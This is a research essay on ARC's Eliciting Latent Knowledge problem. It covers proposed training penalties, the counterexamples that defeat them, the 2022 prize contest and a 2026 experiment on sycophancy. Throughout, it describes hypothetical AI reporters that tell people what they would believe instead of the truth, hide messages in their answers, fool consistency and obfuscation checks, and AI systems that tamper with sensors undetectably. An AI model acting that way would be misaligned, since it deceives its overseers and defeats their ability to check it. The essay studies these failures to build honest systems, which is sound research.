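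Christiano had made a similar argument in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. To answer as a person would, an AI needs its own model of the world, the human model, and what each predicts the sensors will show. To answer honestly, it also needs a map from its own model to the human one. People may have arrived at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, so it should have a fairly short description, but there is no such reason to expect the map to have one. He wasn't very confident in this argument and hoped someone would test it on concrete examples.

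The human simulator may incur an even smaller penalty, because a predictor that forecasts people's behaviour already contains a model of them, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this. Even if trainers found a way to prevent that reuse, the reporter could still learn its own model of people.

### Computation time

The builder could penalize slow reporters, since looking up an answer should be faster than reasoning through the whole scene as a person would. At first the same reply seems to work. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes and the direct translator performs even one operation on each, the translator needs $10^{13}$ operations. A human simulator that needs only $10^9$ is ten thousand times faster.

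But in this case the amount of computation the human simulator needs varies, because it has to find the best explanation for what the camera shows, which can be very hard. The predictor has already done that work in its own terms, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to start again. As the predictor gets better at hard problems of this kind, the direct translator's advantage might grow.

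*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers a strong form of this claim, that a speed penalty should always favour reusing the predictor's net. It objects that whether this holds depends on the measure of speed, such as the depth of the circuit that computes the answer.

The breaker also replies that the labelled clips may not contain any hard problems. Some problems, such as decrypting a message, are certainly too hard for the human simulator, but they are also too hard for the predictor, so clips of them give the direct translator no advantage. Trainers would need clips for which the predictor knows what happened, the label is reliable, and working out the answer from the footage takes a lot of computation. They would also have to make sure direct translation saved more time than any other shortcut.

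Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might construct such a dataset, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They would even accept a reporter that wasn't honest, as long as the penalty had forced it to compute the direct translation internally.

### Reading the predictor too late

The predictor computes the finished footage last, after the variables that describe the diamond, which makes the footage "downstream" of the diamond. The human simulator needs the footage, while the direct translator can read the diamond variables. The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalises it for all the computation that went into them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's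 work.

Suppose the predictor works through events in order, and each minute it simulates takes one unit of computation. At minute 20, a robber covers the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond. At minute 50, the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" once the predictor reaches minute 20. The human simulator needs the predictor to reach minute 50 to determine that people will notice.

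This works because the truth comes before the evidence. The breaker therefore describes a more patient robber.

At minute 5, she tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing a safe diamond whatever happens in the room. She is skilled enough that no person will ever find a clue. She will steal the diamond only if she can do it undetected, and at minute 5 the predictor hasn't yet computed whether she will steal it. She takes it at minute 40.

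The direct translator has to run 40 minutes of simulation. But at minute 5 it is already certain that people will see a diamond and conclude that it is safe. A reporter can therefore save 35 units of computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. This reporter wrongly answers "safe" at minute 5.

Training wouldn't correct this rule. On clips that people label correctly, their beliefs match what happened, so both kinds of argument lead to the right label. If the rule ever saves time on the training clips, it lowers the penalty. In a very large predictor, inferring one more variable takes a lot of computation, so a long search for reasons to stop early can save time overall even if it seldom succeeds.

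Christiano and colleagues add that the vault itself might tamper in this way if nothing else makes the reporter give a reassuring answer.

### Working with many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. In a different predictor, those nodes would stand for something else, and the answers would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them the same way. The builder can therefore penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

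Nobody can count all possible predictors, but trainers could estimate how hard it is to find an alternative predictor for which the reporter's answers still look plausible to people. They would do this by searching for the simplest one. If it is much simpler than the real predictor, the reporter doesn't depend closely on the real one and gets a larger penalty.

A principled reason for this is that the reporter's parameters can do "double duty". Someone who knows the human model of the world and how each part of it corresponds to the predictor already knows a lot about the predictor, so the direct translator can also help shorten the predictor's description. If the saving is large enough, the predictor and the direct translator have a shorter combined description than the predictor and the human simulator.

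Christiano had tried an earlier version of this idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He imagined a world model that takes $N$ = 1 trillion bits, an honest way of answering that takes 10,000 more, and a way of predicting people's answers that takes only 1,000. A plain complexity penalty favours the prediction of people's answers. His alternative was to build a model with both outputs, in two stages:

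1. Specify both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits.
2. Fill in the other half, accepting only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of reliable questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible models of people uses language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits, so the second half takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$.

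The total is $N + 1{,}000$, the same as for a model that only predicts people's answers. Honesty therefore only ties with prediction, and Christiano needed further training data to break the tie. The follow-up *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes many ways a model could cheat. One version of the agreement condition covered only questions that people ought to understand, and a model could satisfy it by representing people who understand nothing.

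The breaker counters the penalty for working with many predictors by proposing a human simulator that has memorized what its predictor looks like. Before each question, it checks a random piece of the predictor. It answers as a person would if the piece matches what it memorized, and with nonsense otherwise. This reporter works with only one predictor, so no reporter can do better on this penalty, and the checks take very little time.

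The memorizing reporter's weakness is the extra space it needs. In the invented example with 30 million nodes, the human simulator took 10 million bits and the direct translator 91 million. If the predictor takes 300 million bits to describe, the memorizing reporter needs 310 million, and a complexity penalty rules it out in favour of the direct translator. If the predictor takes only 1 million bits, the memorizing reporter needs 11 million, and the penalty favours it instead. Christiano and colleagues think that predictors are typically much more complex than reporters, and see significant promise in the penalty for those cases. To defeat the penalty in the worst case, the breaker needs a predictor that is simple to describe but has an enormous number of nodes.

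### A simple predictor that is huge to run

The predictor for Conway's Game of Life, which served earlier to compare the two reporters, is one. The game's three rules are as follows:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.
3. Every other live cell dies, and every other dead cell stays dead.

To make a forecast, the predictor discards the histories of the grid that conflict with what the sensors have shown, rescales the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 1, and picks one. A short program can do this, given enough time.

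The time it needs can be immense. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a write-up of a week's work with Christiano that came before the ARC report, imagines people who see an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel gives the number of live cells in a block of $10^7$ by $10^7$, and a new image arrives every $10^8$ steps. To follow a single history from one image to the next, a program that updates every cell needs

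$$10^{10} \times 10^{10} \times 10^{8} = 10^{28}$$

cell updates.

People in this world use rules of thumb about objects. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, two objects that collide turn into an "Active" region, which grows and shrinks at random. At each step, the region has a 10% chance of becoming "Stable" and a 2% chance of sending out a diagonally moving "D" object.

Now suppose the objects are much bigger, and one occupies a million cells. The direct translator needs its exact cell pattern, which could take about a million bits to store and a million comparisons to recognize. The human simulator needs only the object's size, behaviour and origin, which take hardly more space for a big object than for a small one. Its running time also grows more slowly if people's view of the grid becomes coarser as the objects get bigger. With large enough objects, the direct translator is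 both longer and slower than the human simulator. The memorizing reporter has little to memorize, since the predictor is mostly three rules. All three penalties then favour the wrong reporter.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* also describes something like a theft on the grid. People send a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, across the grid and protect its path with thick walls of cells that never change. An adversary converts part of a wall into churning "soup" that regulates its own cell counts so that it looks like solid wall. A reporter that relies on those counts will wrongly report that the wall is intact.

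One objection is that a good predictor needs a long description, because it has to know not only the rules but also how the world is likely to be arranged at the start, including everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the penalty, though they don't consider the matter completely settled. Both reporters fully capture how people answer questions, so they shorten that part of the predictor's description equally, and the rest of the predictor would still have to make up the difference.

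### Inconsistency across inputs

Trainers could also compare a reporter's answers on different clips. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but people can see the tampering in only one of the clips. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that clip looks like a human simulator.

Statistics can reveal subtler signs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across a range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of these plans repeatedly read the same location in a computer's memory. People can notice this but don't know that it matters. The predictor has learned that these repeated reads can corrupt nearby memory and help to take over the camera, so it predicts a 49% chance of tampering for these plans. The chance of a real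 defence is still 1%, so the camera will show a safe diamond about half the time.

The human simulator uses that forecast and then explains the footage as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator splits the 50% about evenly between them. Either one is enough to explain the footage, so the simulator rarely reports both.

| Reporter | Tampering | Vault stops the robber | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
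|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The two events are independent in the direct translator's answers, but in the human simulator's answers each is much less likely when the other happens. Penalising this negative correlation would favour the direct translator. In a real vault the correlation might be genuine, for instance if the system could do only one of the two, but the human simulator would still exaggerate it.

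Such checks might also make dishonesty require more computation. If a reporter can't predict which other clips the trainers will compare, its answers must be consistent with an enormous number of possible clips. Similarly, in the theory of computation, a questioner with limited computing power can verify far more by questioning two parties separately than by questioning one, because neither knows what the other was asked and their answers have to match. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honest answers might be the way to stay consistent with the least computation.

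The breaker proposes a reporter built to satisfy the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for places where human reasoning would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifts the answers in the opposite direction without changing its predictions about the footage. This reporter could look even more consistent than the direct translator, because people's model of the world contains errors and honest answers will sometimes contradict it.

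To do this, the reporter has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. It could do so by running a model of intermediate size many times, instead of the huge predictor. Suppose the human model has size $N$, the intermediate one $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, and the compute for each run is proportional to model size. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take compute proportional to $2 \times 10^6 N$, which is 500,000 times less than one run of the predictor.

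Christiano and colleagues suspect that no other set of checks would rule out every cheat, because if one did, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. Usually several consistent stories fit the evidence, and people choose among them partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. The researchers describe this argument as very far from watertight, and think that some check might well give the direct translator a large advantage in computation.

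### What ARC left open

Despite these failures, Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful than when they began. They had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that preferred the direct translator. Several penalties could do that in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. This optimism came partly from three strategies specified too loosely to have a clear counterexample.

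One strategy is to extract the honest part of a dishonest reporter. The reporter that the patient robber fools still searches for arguments that the diamond is really safe, but it also accepts arguments about what people will believe. Trainers can't just remove the harmful shortcuts, because they won't know in advance what they are. Instead, people would try, with AI help, to score as well as possible on the regularized training task themselves, while a search found the information that helped them most, as in imitative generalization. If that information included a direct translator, they could use it to answer honestly. This would work only if the penalties were good enough that typical bad reporters relied on direct translation internally. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less likely than not, that they could make the penalties that good.

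Another strategy uses consistency to shorten the reporter as well as the predictor. Suppose a predictor represents the world as quarks. Instead of spelling out which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, trainers could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, then search for an arrangement that fits. A few facts are enough to pick out diamonds, and everything else people know about them serves as a check. This should work best with very simple predictors, where the penalty on working with many predictors fails. But the description must also exclude the human simulator, or the search will find that instead, and it is unclear whether any short description can.

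Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a strategy that they themselves described as vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and both reporters will give answers that respect this, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because of the predictor, which in the simplest case might have one neuron for each of the two facts and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers are consistent mostly because it searches for stories that people would find consistent. If trainers could find the reason for a reporter's consistency, they could penalize complicated reasons, or reasons that have more to do with the reporter than with the predictor. The researchers had no good definition of a "reason", but hoped to arrive at one as they tried to build algorithms.

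Christiano and colleagues also said that if they were given a powerful AI and had very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and distrust any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails has most likely failed by saying what people would say, so a warning that people wouldn't have given deserves attention. This reasoning fails if trainers reward reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues thought these methods could plausibly work in practice on ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly break down on large models that carry out their own optimization.

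### What makes a case hard

ARC turned the counterexamples into the entry requirements for its 2022 contest, where many entrants proposed variants of these penalties. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a hard case. A new strategy had to work when all nine were present, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or incompatible:

1. The predictor's concepts can differ from human ones so severely that the direct translation is very complex to specify.
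2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net is as large as the breaker likes, and single human concepts depend on a fixed fraction of it, so translation takes a great deal of computation.
4. The human simulator can easily reason well enough to match the direct translator's answers on any question a human interrogator thinks of.
5. A model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows what is true.
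6. The predictor has a short description, simpler than the human net, although it is very large.
7. Some plans lead to tampering that the predictor foresees, while nothing about them looks suspicious to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal it.
9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognizably in common with tampering that people can detect.

The last two features deal with hopes that don't involve penalties. One is that people could ask another AI for an experiment to expose the tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the sensors recording the experiment may also be compromised, and that the experiment could itself be new tampering that produces fake evidence of trouble. One might then treat a state as suspect if such evidence takes unusually few steps to produce. But suppose that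 tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. The most thoroughly corrupted state would then look the safest, because an AI that has tampered for 3,100 steps needs 300 steps to expose what it did, but could fake evidence in an untouched vault in 200.

The other hope is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering closely enough for people to recognize it. ARC imagines a deliberately extreme case in which an AI first installs a device that will cut the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any of those actions to make the tampering visible would cut the power and prevent the tampering, so people would have no similar visible case to learn from.

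ARC also warned contestants that a breaker will usually assume you "get what you train for". For any loss a builder proposes, the breaker can imagine a model that chooses its answers purely to minimize that loss. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does. For regularizers, ARC advised contestants to have in mind at least one concrete case with all of the listed features, and to confirm that their penalty prefers the direct translator there.

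## Attempt 3: the 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders to play the builder. It offered $5,000 for any proposed training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published, so that the breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. It offered $50,000 for one that ARC hadn't already considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle.

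ARC received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. An earlier announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), covers the first 30 proposals, which earned a total of $70,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 in that round but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He had encouraged others to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), where he explained that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

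A prize meant that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought a proposal escaped the published counterexamples, not that the proposal would work. ARC described at least one possible failure for every family of prizewinners. Not winning was even weaker evidence about a proposal's quality, because ARC warned that many interesting submissions didn't meet the condition for a prize, that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, and that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

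Several submissions contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. In its list of prizewinners by family, 16 of the 29 entries are under one heading. The contestants had all read the same report and the same list of things to avoid, so some convergence was likely even if there are many other ideas to be found.

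### Answers that carry information

When a theft and a safe diamond produce identical footage, only the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters for answers that are hard to predict, or that change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes.

A dishonest reporter can score very well on this measure by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then picks one of them according to the state. Its answers vary widely, but the variation is unrelated to the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

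The most popular family of winning proposals was meant to reward *useful* information instead. Trainers give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if they help that AI with some task. In the most common version, the second AI guesses the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network. In other versions, it predicts future observations, or attacks and defends sensors. An honest description of the situation would be much easier for the second AI to use than random-looking answers, which may in principle contain information about the activations but could make it very hard to extract with limited computing power.

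This fails if the reporter can hide messages in its answers (steganography). "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal has the diamond on it" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit. The reporter can also use questions that people can't settle. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" nine times in ten. If the answers are independent, honest ones carry about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in all. A reporter that ignores the truth can send 20 bits, as long as the second AI learns to read them. The Alignment Research Center thought such channels were essentially always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to a proposal that hidden messages could defeat.

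To win a prize, contestants had to make hidden messages harder to send. Many limited the reporter to a small set of possible answers, or stripped out variations in wording. Many also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. It would then have to produce a complete story that a person would find plausible, and encode its message in the choice of story.

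ARC's counterexample to these stronger proposals is a world in which the reporter can easily send messages through its answers. The simplest way is to use answers about facts unconnected with anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, but trainers could avoid asking about those. However, whenever a person thinks that tampering is possible, the footage must leave many relevant facts open, including whether tampering has occurred. If the reporter uses its answer about tampering to send a message, people can no longer learn from that answer whether the camera is working. These proposals won prizes because ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that an efficient code of this kind exists.

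One winning entry, *ELK contest submission* (2022) by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, makes the predictor depend on the reporter. The part of the model that forecasts the video can learn about the situation only by asking the reporter questions. A human simulator passes on less of what the model knows than a direct translator does, so the forecasts should be worse whenever they require superhuman understanding. To discourage hidden messages, the researchers suggested penalizing long or high-entropy answers, as well as questions and answers that didn't sound human. When a reader doubted that this would be enough, they replied that an entropy penalty deals with the simple messages, assuming that these have higher entropy than the truth. In the example above, the messages do have higher entropy, at 20 bits compared with 9.4 for the honest answers. The researchers agreed that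 the penalty doesn't address the harder version.

A related strategy lets the predictor hand part of its work to a helper AI that reasons with the human model of the world. The predictor translates its state into human terms, the helper reasons from there, and the predictor translates the result back. Describing only what a person would have concluded anyway saves the predictor no computation, so honesty seems to be the way to save it. But the predictor could save even more by lying. If it needs the result of a long calculation, it can describe a room with a computer running that calculation and say that what happens next depends on the output. The helper then has to do the calculation to predict what happens next.

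Rewarding answers that help a *person* predict the video also doesn't work. The human simulator already has access to the forecast footage and gives the explanation that a person would find most natural for it. Someone who reasons from that explanation will predict the footage better than someone who knows the truth but misunderstands how the world works.

### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

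Several contestants hoped to detect the model of people that a human simulator has to contain. Trainers could test whether the reporter's activations help another model predict human behaviour, or measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts that behaviour well. The test would use behaviour other than the labels, such as how unsure people are about cases they didn't label. Trainers would then penalize a reporter that is easy to convert into a model of people.

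The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are of no use to anyone who reads it. Under a strong version called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with the same outputs was the original. If training produced a reporter scrambled like this, adapting it to predict people would be harder than training a new model of people, and the test would not detect the simulator. The Alignment Research Center thought that much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it received.

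Scrambling makes the reporter larger and slower. The breaker can still imagine a predictor for which a direct translator would be larger and slower than even a scrambled human simulator, because ARC's hard cases allow an arbitrarily large gap between the two. The counterexample is therefore fair in the worst case, but it is weak evidence about what gradient descent would do with an ordinary network. If nothing in training favors hiding the network's model of people, that model might be easy to find, although the penalty itself would favor hiding it.

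Two contestants applied the same idea to the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. They suggested also penalizing any reporter that trainers could easily convert into one of these. This would have caught the memorizing reporter that defeated the original penalty, but not a scrambled version of that reporter.

### A reporter that changes its answers gradually

Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. On the ninth attempt it takes about 4 milliseconds, and the camera just catches it going up. On the tenth it takes about 2 milliseconds and goes up entirely between two frames.

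One strategy is to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. In a series of ten similar thefts, the direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. It infers what happened in the room from the footage, and although a small change in the room makes only a small change in the footage, a small change in the footage need not mean a small change in the room. Sam Marks was the only prizewinner with a proposal of this kind, and he received $20,000, the largest award of the contest, in the first round.

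Trainers can't directly observe how much the world has changed, so they would compare pairs of clips with similar predictor activations. They could also restrict the comparison to questions whose answers should vary smoothly, such as the position of an object. This works if similar activations represent similar situations. But a predictor might represent the world in sentences, and inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence even though it reverses the meaning. The direct translator for such a predictor would keep changing its answers abruptly, and a human simulator's answers could easily change less.

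One might train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for instance so that the footage depends smoothly on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that such a representation may not exist, because even the physical world has sharp thresholds. For example, if a ball only just clears a ridge, slightly less momentum could have left it somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't seen or found any definition of continuity under which the direct translator would reliably change less than the human simulator.

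### Showing the reporter less

ARC had already tried penalizing a reporter for reading the predictor late in its computation, because the human simulator needs the finished footage. Contestants suggested other ways to exploit this need, most of which limit the activations the reporter can use.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read for each question, it can do the same as in the patient robber case and answer as a person would whenever that requires fewer activations than working out the truth. Some contestants replaced the count of activations with a test in which another model tries to reconstruct the footage from whatever the reporter has read. This has the same problem, since working out what people will believe can take less information about the footage than working out the truth.

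Trainers could instead decide in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. This might be reasonable in a simulation of the Game of Life, because everything about one region of the grid is stored in one place. But the predictor might keep a running list of claims in some internal language, where a claim's position depends on when the predictor added it. A reporter that could read only fixed positions couldn't find the claim about the diamond.

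Another option is to train many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, and hope that some selections allow honest answers but not simulated ones. Suppose that direct translation needs a million particular activations and human simulation needs a hundred others. To have even a 37% chance of including the whole million, a selection must keep each activation with probability 0.999999. It then has a 99.99% chance of including the other hundred too. Almost every reporter that could be honest could therefore also simulate a person, and the breaker can choose numbers that are even further apart.

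In two winning entries, one by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and one by a contestant known only as P, another model compresses the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Because the reporter can't reconstruct exactly what a person would see, it should have trouble predicting what that person would believe.

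The compressor, however, still has access to everything. It can run the human simulator itself, calculate how likely a person would think each combination of answers is, and assign shorter codes to the likelier ones. The resulting code contains no information about the footage beyond what the answers imply, and it preserves every mistake the person would make. It's also shorter than an honest code, because it leaves out whatever means nothing to people.

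The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that this is one of the less convincing counterexamples. The obvious way to build such a code is to go through every combination of answers, and 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but relying on one requires an additional pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

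### Changing the predictor's mind

Abram Demski's entry was the only prizewinner in its family. It tests the reporter on situations that never happened:

1. A person questions the reporter about a clip.
2. She chooses a question and a different answer to it, for instance that the diamond is gone.
3. Trainers find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer.
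4. They rerun every part of the predictor's computation that depends on what they changed.
5. The reporter answers other questions from the new state, and the person judges whether those answers are plausible.

In the last step, nobody tells the reporter that anything has changed. The person knows the diamond is gone because she specified that it should be, but a human simulator that sees footage that looks normal will say the diamond is still in the vault. She can recognize that this is wrong even if she would never have detected the theft herself. An operator who stages a theft also knows more than an onlooker, but she is limited to tricks she can carry out. Intervening inside the predictor avoids this limit because it requires no trick.

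Such interventions are easiest if each answer depends on a few fixed places in the predictor, and the predictor that keeps a list of claims has no such places. A more elaborate counterexample works even when trainers can make the changes. The reporter monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When its value is unusual, the reporter decodes it as a note, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing this note in the signal is then the smallest change that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone. Trainers looking for the smallest change will therefore write the note themselves, and all of the reporter's later answers will be consistent with it.

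Demski had found much the same counterexample himself. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) he points out that the bad reporter would look suspicious because it reads its instructions from the same place for every question. He asks whether that could be used to repair the proposal and leaves the question open. A penalty on reading one fixed place would make the trick harder, but the reporter could spread the note over many places or vary where it looks.

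Demski's proposal came from trying to define what it means for a predictor to know something, which ARC had deliberately left informal. He starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, under which someone knows a fact if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Demski thinks we shouldn't interpret "if it were false" as an intervention. For example, a predictor that has seen someone push the first domino in a row knows that the last one will fall. If we intervene to hold up the last domino, the predictor still expects it to fall, so by this test it never knew. He therefore prefers to measure how strongly the reporter's statements correlate with the facts. He adds that a high correlation in training doesn't guarantee a high correlation once the system is in use, which is also where the baseline strategy failed.

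### Training reporters in small steps

The penalties in ARC's report fail when the direct translator for a large predictor is more complex than the human simulator. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for a way around this. They proposed training a sequence of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalizing only the difference between consecutive reporters.

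Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits, as in the earlier examples, and the first predictor is so simple that its direct translator takes only 1 million. The direct translator then has the smaller penalty. Each new predictor requires another 1 million bits of translation, while switching to the human simulator would take 10 million. Continuing with direct translation therefore has the smaller penalty at every step, even after 90 steps, when the whole translator has grown to 91 million bits. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because that takes smaller updates than becoming dishonest.

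This depends on the predictors' representations of the world changing gradually. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that starts with one way of forecasting, such as tracking every cell in the Game of Life, and then develops another, such as tracking gliders. At first it might give the new method so little weight that its forecasts hardly change. But an honest reporter has to learn to translate the entire new method before it can use any of it. If that takes 40 million bits at once, adding the human simulator instead would take fewer, at 10 million. The result would be a reporter that answers honestly about what the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a person for the rest.

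The predictor might contain its own translation between the two methods, which the reporter could use. For example, a predictor that tracks gliders in most of the grid might convert them into cells wherever it needs more detail. ARC allows for this, but the breaker can assume that the predictor gains more accuracy by using the same bits for the new method instead, until the old one is obsolete.

### Labels from evaluators who don't exist

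Other contestants tried to improve the training data. Some wanted to train in simulated worlds, where the programmers know what happened. The simulations would have to be extremely varied and realistic, and if trainers added real clips to make up for the simulations' shortcomings, the reporter might translate honestly on simulated clips but simulate a human on real ones. Others hid random parts of the input, so that a human simulator would have to guess which clues the labeller had seen. The simulator could still make the best guess available, using the fact that people label only clips they feel sure about. Another proposal was to train many reporters and keep those that agree, which helps only if some of them are honest to begin with.

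A more ambitious idea was to train on judgements of increasing quality and extrapolate. Suppose there is a series of evaluators, each more careful than the last, whose judgements eventually become correct, and let $H(n)$ be the $n$th evaluator's answer. Trainers collect the answers $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hope that the reporter generalizes to the truth, or at least to $H(K)$ for some enormous $K$.

The reporter could stop improving too soon. Suppose the evaluators in training take between one and ten days per clip. The reporter might learn to answer like an evaluator with twenty days, who would do better than any evaluator in training but would still miss tampering that takes a year to uncover. In ARC's hard cases, simulating that evaluator is simpler and faster than translating directly, so training doesn't favour a reporter that answers truthfully.

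Trainers can prevent this failure by attaching the number $n$ to each answer. The reporter then has to reproduce the one-day evaluator's mistakes when $n = 1$ and avoid them when $n = 10$, so it can't succeed by imitating a single evaluator. After training, they set $n$ to a million. But the Alignment Research Center thought that the simplest way to do well in training was to model how the answers for each $n$ were actually produced. Since no process ever produced an answer with $n$ equal to a million, a reporter that has learned how the answers were produced will treat the number as an error, or answer in some other way unrelated to a perfect evaluator.

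ARC had raised the same worry about a proposal to predict the readings of imaginary sensors. A model would learn to map a sensor's description to its reading, and people could then ask for readings from any number of sensors that nobody had installed. In training, however, every description belongs to a sensor that exists. ARC pointed out that if the model can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, it would naturally infer that something odd has happened to the data. Installing the extra sensors and hiding their readings from the model doesn't solve the problem either, because a human simulator could predict those readings and answer as if the labeller had seen them.

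More than four years later, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tried a method very similar to the numbered evaluators on language models. Each training example includes a plain-language description of how someone will judge the answer. These descriptions are accurate, even though the judges are flawed. At deployment, developers instead describe a better judge than any they could provide in training.

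In the first of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to 3,240 pairs of political prompts from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses in three ways: without labels, with labels naming the point of view, and with those labels shuffled among the responses. They tested the resulting models on 1,350 new pairs, using an "unbiased" label absent from training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each pair of answers treated the two sides evenly.

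In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. To simulate a judge who likes to hear that the answer is correct, the researchers gave each example a suggestibility $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The label gave $s$ as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. At test time the label was 0%, representing a judge who can't be flattered.

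| | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums the model approved | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on the sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled ones didn't, so the improvement came from what the model had learned about the labels, not from the extra text in the prompt. The results on sums varied widely between training runs. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow them, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. In the political experiment, models from the same family wrote the training responses and acted as the judge, so the researchers treat the result only as an indication of the effect's direction.

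ARC's counterexample applies in principle, since the method asks a model to respond to an evaluator that its training could never have included. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an earlier forum post about the method, calls this problem "roll to disbelieve". A model could use the label as a key for looking up which real evaluation it went with, or it could believe the label's description. The researchers expect the model to believe the description at least to some extent, because it often tells the model something about the evaluation that the model would otherwise be unsure of. They also see no reason why a label that is a poor key should be a worse source of truth. But they remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more attention.

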